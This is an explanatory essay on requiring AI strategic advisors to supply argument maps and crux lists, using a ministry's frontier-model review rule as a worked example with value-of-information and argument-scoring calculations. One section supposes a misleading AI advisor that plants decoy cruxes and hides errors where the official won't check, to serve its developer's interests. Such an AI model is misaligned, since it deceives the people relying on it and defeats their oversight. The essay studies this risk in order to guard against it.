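# Argument maps and crux lists as a way to check strategic advice from AI systems

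## What argument maps and crux lists are, and what they are asked to do

Argument maps and crux lists set out the reasoning behind a piece of advice so that someone other than the advisor can check it. An argument map is a diagram showing which claims support or oppose which others. A claim is a crux if changing one's mind about it would change the conclusion or the decision, and a crux list is the advisor's own list of the cruxes for its recommendation. The encyclopedia entry *Argument Mapping* (2009) traces the diagrams to a nineteenth-century logic textbook and notes that, after long use in teaching, they had begun to spread to intelligence analysis and policy work. Requiring them of an AI system that advises on strategy is a newer idea.

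The idea addresses a practical problem: an AI system can work through hundreds of documents and return thirty pages of advice within the hour, but the official who asked for it has no time to redo the analysis and often lacks the knowledge. She can trust all of it, or she can look for a part that she is able to check and that matters enough to be worth checking. Finding that part is hard. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) observes that a language model's output usually contains its reasons, but in so much text that readers struggle to use them. Some reasons never appear in the text. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has in effect decided that those inputs do not matter, but a researcher could read its whole report without learning about that decision.

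People already bring large decisions to AI systems, or soon will. For Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a researcher gave invented cases to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the head of an AI company asks what to do when the safety team wants to pause development and competitors seem unlikely to pause. The replies mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and rarely questioned how the person was making the decision. The author calls the exercise exploratory and judged the replies against a personal view of good advice, so it is weak evidence about AI advisors in general. However, the replies illustrate the kind of document an official may have to assess.

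### The parts of a map

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Premises and conclusions are claims, which are statements that a person can agree or disagree with. "Reviews will run past six months" is a claim, but the question "Will reviews run late?" and the instruction "Hire more reviewers" are not.

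Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, have students put one claim in each box, written as a full sentence with no reasoning in it. "Reviews will run late because there are too few reviewers" therefore takes two boxes, joined by a support link because the shortage is a reason to expect delay. An objection is a claim or group of claims that counts against another claim or against the step from one claim to the next. "The ministry can borrow reviewers from universities" is an objection to the claim that there are too few reviewers.

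Joint premises support a conclusion only in combination. In an example from Davies and colleagues, Rome's beauty is a reason to holiday there whatever else is true, but our need to visit your relatives is a reason to go only if the trip would let us visit them. If a joint premise turns out to be false, the whole reason it belongs to can fail, while any independent reason still stands. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), a conference paper, holds that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given set of premises works jointly or separately. If so, whoever draws the map has some freedom over how fragile the argument looks.

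An unstated premise is a claim that an argument needs but its author has left out. For example, someone might argue that the painting *Blue Poles* will not have lasting broad appeal because art must represent the world to have it. This argument leaves out the premise that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding such gaps. Every important term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, and every important term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or another premise. Readers can apply these rules mechanically, without knowing the subject, which is part of the appeal of using maps to check an expert.

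### A ministry asks about outside review

Suppose that a ministry asks an AI advisor whether to require a six-month outside review before developers release frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. The advisor recommends the requirement and supplies a map in which eight further claims bear on that recommendation:

- Recommendation: the ministry should require a six-month outside review before developers release a frontier model.
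  - In support, three joint premises:
    - Outside reviewers catch dangerous faults that developers miss.
      - In support: in a trial last year, outside reviewers found serious faults in models that developers had cleared for release.
    - Developers will repair the faults that reviewers report.
    - Preventing the harm from those faults is worth a six-month delay.
  - In opposition, two joint premises:
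    - Reviews will run past six months.
      - In support: the country has too few qualified reviewers.
        - In opposition: the ministry can borrow reviewers from universities.
    - Developers who face a longer delay will release their models abroad first.

Advisors tend to leave unstated the claim that preventing the harm is worth the delay. The argument "Reviewers catch faults and developers repair them, so the ministry should require six months of review" has no premise about six months or about what the ministry ought to value, though it sounds complete. Applying the first of the two rules reveals this gap. Once the missing claim has its own box, the official can see that evidence about reviewers will not settle it.

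The ministry's argument is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a practical one, since it ends in a course of action. It is also not deductive, which means that its premises can all be true without guaranteeing the conclusion, and a further premise can undermine it. For example, if developers were already paying for thorough outside reviews voluntarily, the requirement would add little, though all eight claims might still be true. An official can therefore verify the claim in every box and still make a bad decision because the map omits a relevant consideration.

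### Cruxes, and the judgment that remains

The official tests whether a claim is a crux by imagining that she no longer believes it. If she stopped believing that outside reviewers catch faults that developers miss, the rule would have no reason left in its favour and the recommendation would fail, so that claim is a crux. The trial result that supports the claim may not be one, because she could learn that the trial was badly run and still trust outside review because of how it has worked in aviation. It is harder to tell whether "Reviews will run past six months" is a crux, since an overrun may be tolerable. Whether it would change the decision depends on how likely an overrun is and how much harm it would do, and a plain diagram of boxes and links doesn't show either.

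To measure cruxes, researchers have had to define them more narrowly. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) treats a crux as a smaller question whose answer would shift belief about a larger one. If the larger question is whether the United States will have a recession within two years, the paper regards "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" as a good crux. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is a poor one, because nobody could say what would count as an answer. The paper scores cruxes by value of information, which is how far knowing the answer would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the larger question.

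Reber and colleagues instead compare many rollouts, which are complete runs of a model on a question, including its reasoning and answer. They define a crux as a question that the rollouts answer differently and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. A belief that appears in all the rollouts does not count, even if the recommendation depends on it. For example, if every rollout on the ministry's question included the assumption that developers repair reported faults, comparing the rollouts would not reveal it. Results under this definition are relevant to crux lists, but they cover only the points on which a model's rollouts differ, so they leave out errors that the model makes consistently.

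The remaining judgment is what the human must still decide after reading the map and the crux list. A map opens the reasoning to inspection but does not necessarily make this task small. The Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* describes a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. The map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, drawn from about 8,000 hours of research, and is too large to show on one screen. No official will read all of that before a vote. The crux list is supposed to make the task small by directing an official to the few boxes on the map where her time is best spent. If the list names the claim about what reviewers catch and the claim about overruns, she has to look into those two claims and judge whether they are the right ones to check.

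That last question is open because the list can be wrong. A crux is misstated if the advisor leaves it out, presents it as settled, words it misleadingly, or replaces it with a less important claim. Suppose the draft rule doesn't require developers to act on a review, but the advisor marks "developers will repair the faults that reviewers report" as beyond dispute. The official will then spend her week checking other claims.

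### Advisors that err and advisors that mislead

Advice can be bad because the advisor errs or because it misleads. An erring advisor tries to answer the question but gets something wrong, for example by overestimating the supply of reviewers or missing that the draft rule doesn't cover repairs. A misleading advisor arranges what the reader sees to bring about a particular outcome. Its training or instructions lead it to steer towards that outcome whether or not the reader would choose it on a fair view of the evidence.

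A mistaken advisor and a misleading one could both give the ministry the same map, with the same gap in it. The mistaken advisor's errors are not placed to avoid the claims the official will check, so checking a few tells her something about the rest, but a misleading advisor can put its errors where she will not look. If it wanted the rule adopted to hold up its developer's rivals, it might list the risk of overruns as the main crux, expecting her to investigate, find the schedule manageable and approve. Every sentence she checked would be true. Asking again, or asking a second copy of the same system, may expose a chance error but is likely to reproduce a slant. The format itself offers little protection. Davies and colleagues warn teachers that mapping software does not check what students put in the boxes.

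An advisor can have a preference without being misleading. Forethought's draft guidance would let an AI system raise considerations the user had not asked about, as long as it does so openly. In one model answer, the system recommends more computing power for safety research and says that its reasoning is based partly on the benefit to society, beyond the company's near-term priorities. Knowing this, the user can discount the advice accordingly.

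Both kinds of fault are hard to detect in strategic advice. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained, but the ministry may wait years to learn whether its rule prevented a disaster, and it can never observe what would have happened without the rule. There are also few cases to compare, since only a handful of governments will have tried anything similar, under different laws and with different developers. An advisor's record on such questions is therefore short, and luck accounts for much of it. The question of whether the ministry should require a review also has no resolution date. Dai and colleagues could score their models only because they used 293 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events, and asked for cruxes that would resolve within a 30-day window.

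Strategic advice also mixes values with facts. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, uses the example of the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if the claim is true, we can't conclude from it whether a lockdown was a mistake without estimating the damage, weighing it against the benefits, and adopting some view of what is good. A critic who objects on civil rights grounds may reject the weighing altogether. The ministry's claim that safety is worth six months also mixes values with facts, so an official who accepts the advisor's figure for it lets the advisor make a political choice as well as a technical one.

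### Where opinion divides

There are three views of the requirement. The first is that a map with named cruxes leaves the reader a judgment small enough to make well and open enough to inspect. The second is that strategic judgment is largely weighing and framing, which a diagram of claims leaves out or distorts. Alexander makes this objection to argument maps in general. The third is that the requirement helps a dishonest advisor, because whoever chooses the cruxes directs the reader's attention.

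These views differ on four points, and there is evidence on each. One is whether maps help readers. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, argues that reasoning is complex and that pictures help people cope with complexity. But the studies he reviews tested students before and after courses in mapping, and he knew of no large randomised trial. The studies therefore may not show whether a map made by an AI system helps an official who has not taken such a course.

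Another question is whether AI systems can name their own cruxes, and the early results are discouraging. Dai and colleagues found that the best models they tested only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. In tests by Reber and colleagues, the cruxes that models named in advance matched the actual disagreements among rollouts less well than a random shuffle would have.

The views also differ on whether settling the cruxes is enough to settle the question. In Alexander's experience, most people who are forced to give up a false fact keep making the same argument on other grounds, so the fact was never a crux for them. The Society Library replies that maps serve people outside the dispute, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow, who may have no position to defend.

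Reber and colleagues expect that in high-stakes settings one model will make the recommendation and a different one will judge whether to trust it. This helps catch a misleading advisor's misstated crux only if the second model can find the omitted claim without relying on the first model's account of what matters.

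## How to tell whether a claim is a crux, and how much it matters

The official tests whether a claim is a crux by supposing that it is false and seeing whether the conclusion changes. This is a flip test. It needs no numbers, and she can apply it to any box on a map. The entry *double crux* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives the example of someone who thinks a lake is safe to swim in but would change their mind if persuaded that there were crocodiles in it.

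The test counts too many claims as cruxes when premises support a conclusion only jointly. The ministry's recommendation loses its support if any of the three joint premises in its favour is false, so all three are cruxes. Many background assumptions are also cruxes, such as the assumption that the ministry has the legal power to impose the rule. Nobody doubts that assumption, so checking it would waste an official's time.

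### When either of two reasons is enough

The flip test can also miss claims that matter. Suppose the advisor adds a second, independent reason for the rule: developers who expect an outside review test their own models more carefully. Suppose either reason would justify the rule alone. When the official imagines that reviewers catch nothing new, the recommendation still holds because developers test more carefully. When she instead imagines that developers test no more carefully, it still holds because of what reviewers catch. Neither claim passes the flip test, even though the recommendation would have no support if both were false.

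The same problem arises in the study of causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider a candidate who wins a vote 11–0. A test that changes one vote at a time finds that nobody caused the victory, because no single vote made the difference. They therefore let other votes change first. If five voters had switched sides, each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's becomes decisive. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 vote, and each member of the majority has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 vote.

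By the same count, each of the ministry's two reasons has a degree of 1/2, because each becomes decisive only after one other claim fails. The official could merge the two into one claim, "the review makes released models safer, by one route or the other", which passes the flip test. Whether a claim is a crux therefore depends partly on how the advisor divides the argument into boxes. Shared evidence can also be a crux. If the evidence for both reasons comes from last year's trial, the trial is a crux even though neither reason is.

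Chockler and Halpern's measure assumes that the reader already knows the relevant facts, but the official doesn't know them and needs to decide which ones to find out.

### What an answer is worth to the decision

The value of information depends on how likely a claim is to be true and how much is at stake. Suppose the review is worth +10 to the ministry if reviewers catch faults that developers miss, and −4 if they do not, because the delay then brings no benefit. Having no review is worth 0. The official thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

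| What the official does | Reviewers catch missed faults | Reviewers do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the rule without finding out | +10 | −4 | 3 |
| Rejects the rule without finding out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds out, then decides | +10 (adopts) | 0 (rejects) | 5 |

Without further inquiry, her best choice is to adopt, which is worth 3 on average. If she could learn the answer first, she would adopt only when the review works, and the average would rise to 5. The value of information is the difference, 2. In general:

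value of information = (average worth of the best choice once the answer is known) − (worth of the best choice now)

The result is also a price limit, so a study that settled the question would be worth commissioning if it cost less than 2 on the same scale. Dai and colleagues cite two sources for this idea, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

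The same test applies to the length of the delay. If a short review would raise the worth of adopting by 1 and a long one would lower it by 1, again at even odds, adopting is worth 4 or 2. Both are better than 0, so the official would adopt either way, and the value of learning the length first is 0. With these figures, "Reviews will run past six months" is not a crux, though it may describe a real drawback that the ministry should plan for. It would become a crux if the length of the review raised or lowered the worth of adopting by more than 3. With a change of 4, adopting would be worth 7 or −1, and learning the answer first would be worth 0.5.

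Few inquiries settle a question. After a good second trial, the official might be 80% confident that reviewers catch missed faults, and after a bad one, 20% confident. With these payoffs, adopting the rule is worth 14p − 4, where p is her probability that the review works, so she should adopt it if p is above 2/7 (about 29%). She would therefore adopt after a good trial, which is worth 7.2, and reject after a bad one, which is worth 0. The average is 3.6, compared with 3 without the trial, so the trial is worth 0.6, much less than the 2 that certainty would add.

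### What an answer does to belief

An advisor may not know what decision its reader faces, or the reader may face several. A second measure leaves the decision out and asks how much an answer would reduce uncertainty. It uses entropy, which is highest when a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced and zero when the answer is certain. For a probability x,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The unit is the bit. An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 has an entropy of about 0.72. Dai and colleagues define the value of a crux as the expected reduction in entropy:

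value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the larger claim, q is the probability that the crux is true, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the larger claim if the crux turns out true or false, respectively. The second trial starts at p = 0.5 and moves the probability of the larger claim to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. This reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of about 0.28 bits.

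The formula accounts for how likely each answer is, which some older measures do not. Suppose a yes to some question would raise the official's confidence from 50% to 99%, but a yes has only a 1% chance. The question is worth about 0.01 bits, because she will almost certainly hear a no and learn very little from it.

The best question to ask can depend on which of the two measures is used. The table compares the second trial with two other studies the ministry might commission on whether reviewers catch missed faults. The calculations for all three start from even odds and use the payoffs above.

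| Study | Confidence afterwards | Reduction in entropy | Worth to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second trial | 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.28 bits | 0.6 |
| Survey of reviewers | 0.9 (one chance in three) or 0.3 (two in three) | 0.26 bits | 0 |
| Audit of past reviews | 0.6 (four chances in five) or 0.1 (one in five) | 0.13 bits | 0.52 |

The official would learn about twice as much from the survey as from the audit. But even a bad survey result would leave her at 30%, just above the 29% at which adopting stops being worthwhile, so she would adopt either way. The audit usually tells her little, but one time in five it prevents a serious mistake. Dai and colleagues note that measures of this kind are not interchangeable and can rank the same questions differently. The two measures coincide when the task is to state a probability that is then scored against what happens using a logarithmic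 rule. A forecaster's job is close to that, but an official has to adopt or reject a rule, and she may pick the wrong question to investigate if she ranks cruxes by bits.

The belief measure handles redundant reasons better than the decision measure does. In the earlier case, either better fault-finding or more careful testing would justify the rule. Suppose each has an independent chance of one half, and the rule is worth +10 if at least one holds and −4 if neither does. If the official learns that one is false, she still adopts the rule, because its expected value is 3. Learning about either claim alone is therefore worth nothing to the decision, although learning about both is worth 1. Like the flip test, the decision measure misses the importance of each claim when they are checked one at a time. The belief measure, which uses entropy, gives each claim about 0.31 bits, because if one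 is false, the case for the rule depends entirely on the other.

### Maps that compute their conclusion

Unlike the plain diagrams described so far, quantitative bipolar argumentation gives each claim a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength before counting the claims linked to it. "Bipolar" means that links can either support or attack. A fixed rule then works upwards from the lowest claims to calculate a final score for the conclusion. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use such maps to get true-or-false verdicts from language models, in a method they call ArgLLMs. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and the rule calculates the claim's final score. If that score is above 0.5, the system labels the claim true. The researchers chose this threshold because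 it suited the task and did not tune it.

Their main rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporters of a claim into one strength, and all its attackers into another. For strengths v₁ to vₙ,

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

and with no supporters or no attackers the strength on that side is 0. Call the base score b, the combined support s and the combined attack a. The final score is then

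- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is stronger,
- b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger,
- b if the two are equal.

In the ministry example, the recommendation has a base score of 0.5, and the system recommends the rule if the final score is above a threshold of 0.5. The three joint premises in favour count as one supporter with a strength of 0.8, and the two joint premises against count as one objector with a strength of 0.6. Support is stronger by 0.2, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system recommends the rule. Removing the supporter lowers the score to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, while removing the objector raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Only the supporter is a crux at this threshold, because only its removal changes the recommendation.

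Which claim is the crux depends on the threshold as well as the scores. If the ministry required a score of 0.7 before imposing a new burden on industry, the same map would lead it to reject the rule. Removing the supporting claim would then leave the decision unchanged, while removing the opposing claim would reverse it, so the opposing claim would be the crux.

The joint premises had to be grouped because DF-QuAD treats every supporter as a separate reason. Three supporters with a strength of 0.8 each combine to 0.992. But if the case needs all three premises, and each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the case has only a 51% chance of holding. So an advisor that gives each joint premise its own support link makes a fragile argument look nearly certain.

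A computed map is useful because a reader can change it and see how the verdict changes. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly judges a claim false. A user notices that the argument against the claim is fallacious and lowers that argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application with a slider for each score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. It limits the maps it generates to two layers of argument to avoid overloading users. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue for using this approach in medicine and other high-stakes fields, with a language model proposing arguments and a fixed procedure evaluating them. They add that people will need to know which conclusions are most sensitive to changes in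 the premises, which amounts to asking for the cruxes.

Removing claims one at a time to measure their contributions runs into the same problem with redundant reasons. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) considers a conclusion with a base score of 0.5 and two attackers of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD, the two attackers reduce the score to 0. Either would do so alone, so removing just one leaves the score at 0 and makes that attacker appear to contribute nothing. The paper shows that Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, avoid this problem. The method averages the effect of adding a claim over all the combinations of other claims already present. An attacker lowers the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so each contributes −0.25.

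The flip test can also miss a claim that affects the conclusion only at intermediate strengths. In another of Kampik and colleagues' examples, one claim strengthens both a reason for the conclusion and two reasons against it. The conclusion's score is 0.5 when the claim's strength is 0, about 0.37 when it is 0.5, and 0.5 again when it is 1. A reader who flipped the claim from fully true to fully false would see no change and might conclude that it didn't matter. A ministry's map could easily contain such a claim. For example, "The reviews will be thorough" makes it more likely that reviewers catch faults, but also that reviews run late and that developers go abroad.

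When claims interact, testing them one at a time can also give the wrong sign. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a map in which two arguments each lower the conclusion's score when tested alone but raise it when tested together. Testing claims in groups can catch this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of claims. The ministry's eight claims form 28 pairs, which software can check instantly and an official could check by hand. The 5,862 entries on the Society Library's Diablo Canyon map form more than 17 million pairs.

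Researchers choose among several scoring rules, and *ArgLLM-App* offers three. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes both DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy rule, which adds the supporters' scores, subtracts the attackers' scores, and dampens small differences. If the net support is E, the rule moves the claim's score towards 1 (or towards 0, if E is negative) by the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the remaining distance. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses QuAD, which calculates one score from the attackers alone and another from the supporters alone, and averages them when a claim has both. The table applies DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and QuAD to the ministry's map. In the last column, the advisor has replaced the objection of 0.6 with two separate objections of 0.5.

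| Rule | Full map | Without the supporter | Without the objector | Two objectors of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| QuAD | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

On the original map, the recommendation stands under all three rules and the supporter is its only crux. On the altered map, quadratic energy rejects the recommendation and the other two rules accept it. Under QuAD, even a supporter with a strength of 0 raises the score, which is 0.35 if the official leaves that supporter on the map and 0.20 if she removes it. DF-QuAD gives 0.20 in both cases. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) points out that DF-QuAD always returns the same result for the same map and scores. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculation, but repeating it does not test the scores or show that DF-QuAD was the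 right rule to use.

### What the measures take as given

The advisor may supply every input to these measures. The payoffs are the most political of these inputs. If the ministry put the loss from a useless six-month delay at 12 instead of 4, adopting would be worth −1, and its best choice without further inquiry would be to have no review. Finding out whether reviewers catch faults would then be worth 5 instead of 2, even though no fact about reviewers has changed. The scores on a computed map hide this kind of judgment further, because the rule has no separate place for payoffs, and the claim that safety is worth six months receives a number between 0 and 1 like any other.

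Probabilities affect the result just as much. If the advisor puts the chance that reviewers catch missed faults at 90% instead of 50%, the value of checking falls from 2 to 0.4, whether the advisor is mistaken or deliberately misleading. Dai and colleagues took probabilities from prediction-market prices just before and just after a crux resolved, instead of asking an advisor. They still could not calculate the value of any single crux, because the formula also needs the chance of each answer and the belief that would have followed the answer that didn't come true. They therefore report averages over many cruxes. The ministry has no market to consult, but it can check whether the advisor's figures are consistent, although consistent figures can still be wrong. The present probability must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their chances, so an advisor that gives a claim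 50% now and says that a study would move it to either 80% or 60% has made an error.

In ArgLLMs, the same model writes the arguments and scores them. When Freedman and colleagues tested the method, much of its accuracy came from the base score the model gave the conclusion at the outset, which no argument on the map explains. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and claims adapted from medical exam questions. The model was right 85% of the time when they simply asked it. With a computed map, it was right 80% to 83% of the time when it supplied its own base score for the claim, but only 74% to 76% when they fixed that score at a neutral 0.5 so that the result depended only on the arguments.

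The set of claims is the hardest input to check. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, which shatters when Suzy's rock hits it first. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children are causes. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause. They note that the equations in such a model are usually obvious, but the choice of variables may not be. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a disease the drug treats. If a physician then adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, the recommendation can reverse. Until the physician added that condition, no test of the claims on the map could have identified it as a crux. The official can use the sliders to test any claim on the advisor's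 map, but she has to think of missing claims herself.

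## The case for requiring a map with named cruxes

Proponents argue that the map helps the official even if she has to think of missing claims herself. They compare her with someone who has only a thirty-page memo and must reach one verdict on the whole document. That reader may doubt a figure on page 12 without being able to tell whether the recommendation depends on it.

With a map, she can break that verdict into narrower questions about single claims, such as whether the country has enough reviewers. She can answer one without settling the others, and she can use the crux list to decide where to start.

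She can also pass each question to someone who knows the subject. A statistician can assess last year's trial without having an opinion on AI policy. A government lawyer can read the draft rule and report the same afternoon that it does not require developers to fix anything. Neither could have judged the whole memo. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, considers this kind of delegation one of the main advantages of dividing up a task.

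A map also helps people find where they disagree. Suppose the trade department opposes the rule and the ministry's safety team supports it. When they compare maps, they may find they agree about what reviewers catch and disagree only about whether developers would release their models abroad first. They can then look for evidence on that claim instead of exchanging memos about the rule.

Named cruxes also let officials check the advisor's accuracy later. Within a year or two, the ministry will know whether reviews ran past six months and whether developers repaired the reported faults, even if the rule's overall effect is still unknown. If the advisor gave probabilities for these claims, officials can score them. After dozens of recommendations, they will know how far to trust the advisor's factual claims, though not whether it chose the right claims as cruxes.

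### Why a diagram instead of prose

The first step of this argument assumes that readers can see how claims support each other more easily on a map than in a memo. Van Gelder (2007), who helped develop the mapping program Rationale, points out that prose writers have few ways to show how claims fit together. They can use words such as "because" and "hence", sentence order, paragraph breaks, and hints in the meaning. In one of his examples, a sentence describes dogs, wolves and chimps as social animals like us, and the next denies that humans alone invented morality. The reader has to work out which sentence is the reason and which the conclusion. A map shows this through colour and position before she has read either one.

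His other reason is that people can hold only a few items in short-term memory. Van Gelder suggests trying to play noughts and crosses without pen and paper, which most people find difficult, although the game is far simpler than most policy arguments. A map keeps the whole argument in view, so the reader can concentrate on assessing it.

Van Gelder had in mind people who know the conventions of mapping and use a map to do their own reasoning. An official who receives a finished map from an AI system gets the visible structure and the aid to memory, but not the discipline of building the map, to which Davies and colleagues attribute much of the benefit for students. They also hold that faults which dense prose can hide are easy to see in a badly built map, and this would help someone who only reads the map. In his later review, van Gelder acknowledged that researchers had done little work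 on why mapping helps. Both of his reasons are plausible, but only experiments can show whether readers find more errors with a map.

### Hard questions answered in small pieces

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into many small ones, each of which someone can check. The research organisation Ought introduces it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. If each copy can call on 100 more, the second layer has 10,000 copies, and none of them needs to understand the whole problem. Ought wanted to know which questions such a group could and could not answer.

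Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, observes that we know how to train an AI system only when we have a clear metric or can easily judge its output. We have neither for a question such as "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" Ought therefore distinguishes outcome-based systems, whose supervisors judge the final result, from process-based systems, whose supervisors judge the steps of the reasoning. Strategic advice is a good candidate for process-based supervision because we learn its results late or not at all.

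Ought (2020) tested a version of this with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as evidence against each step. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its argument looked sound.

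Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave this result after seeing the data, and with other cut-offs only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also rated the same step very differently. The experiment therefore offers modest support for factored cognition, by suggesting that people who see one step at a time can catch some bad arguments, at least when the arguments are about a page of text.

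The method also rejected more than half of the true claims, which suggests a drawback of splitting a judgment into smaller questions. If the official is right about each of four questions 90% of the time, and her errors are independent, she is right about all four only 66% of the time. Splitting the judgment helps her only if she answers the smaller questions much more reliably than she would have answered the large one.

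### What intelligence agencies already require

Intelligence analysts advise on questions much like the ministry's, and their managers have long asked them to show what their conclusions rest on. In the 1990s, Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, promoted a method called linchpin analysis, which Jack Davis describes in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts identified the "drivers", the variables most likely to decide the outcome, and stated their "linchpins", the assumptions about those drivers that the argument depended on. MacEachin had learned from blunt policy officials which kinds of analysis they could use.

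A few years later, US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RAND quotes the commission that investigated the error as finding that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Poor sources also contributed to the failure, so it was not a test of linchpin analysis. But MacEachin's campaign had evidently not been enough to make analysts question an assumption that nearly everyone shared.

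Congress responded in 2004 with a law that set four standards for analysis. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), a 2007 directive raised the number to eight, and its 2015 revision raised it to nine. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should explain what it would mean for their judgment if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment.

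An analyst who followed these rules on the ministry's question might write: "We assume that developers will repair the faults that reviewers report. If they do not, the rule will bring little benefit. We would reconsider if a developer released a model with a reported fault still in it." This statement is close to an entry on a crux list. The directive does not require a map, although Lengbeyer (2014), in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, argues that analysts should use maps. He illustrates the method with the question of Iraq's nuclear activities around 2002. He also concedes that the method's value depends on how it compares with rival methods, which a worked example cannot show.

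Each agency must review its own reports against the directive's standards, and ODNI runs a wider review that informs Congress. These reviews measure compliance, which may not make judgments more accurate. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify this link to accuracy as an assumption behind the directive. The directive also assumes that the standards capture good reasoning and that reviewers can apply them consistently. In two controlled experiments, they found practical obstacles to applying the standards consistently. In a further experiment, fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but averages across raters were more reliable.

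Evidence on related methods is also thin. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for testing assumptions and comparing explanations. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that U.S. intelligence agencies increasingly used these techniques but did not systematically evaluate them. In their pilot study, reports that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than other reports, but some still left key assumptions unclear. None of this work measured whether naming linchpins makes judgments more accurate.

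The precedents show that a large organisation can write such a requirement and keep it in force for years. But ODNI backs its requirement for American agencies with mandatory annual training in the standards and an ombudsman to whom analysts can report bias or political pressure. A ministry that asked an AI system for a crux list would need to find substitutes for both.

### Proposals for AI advisors

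Current proposals for AI advice cover parts of the requirement. Forethought's draft text encourages an AI system to draw out the user's own cruxes. In one sample reply, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development, and the AI asks under what conditions the company would pause even if its rivals did not. It adds that publishing the answer would help keep the company honest. In another, the AI suggests that an executive dividing computing power among teams might want a process that sets out the key uncertainties and trade-offs, instead of a meeting where the teams lobby. The draft does not ask the AI system to list the claims its own recommendation depends on. It also advises against reframing a question when the user would find that frustrating, so an official in a hurry might not be challenged at all.

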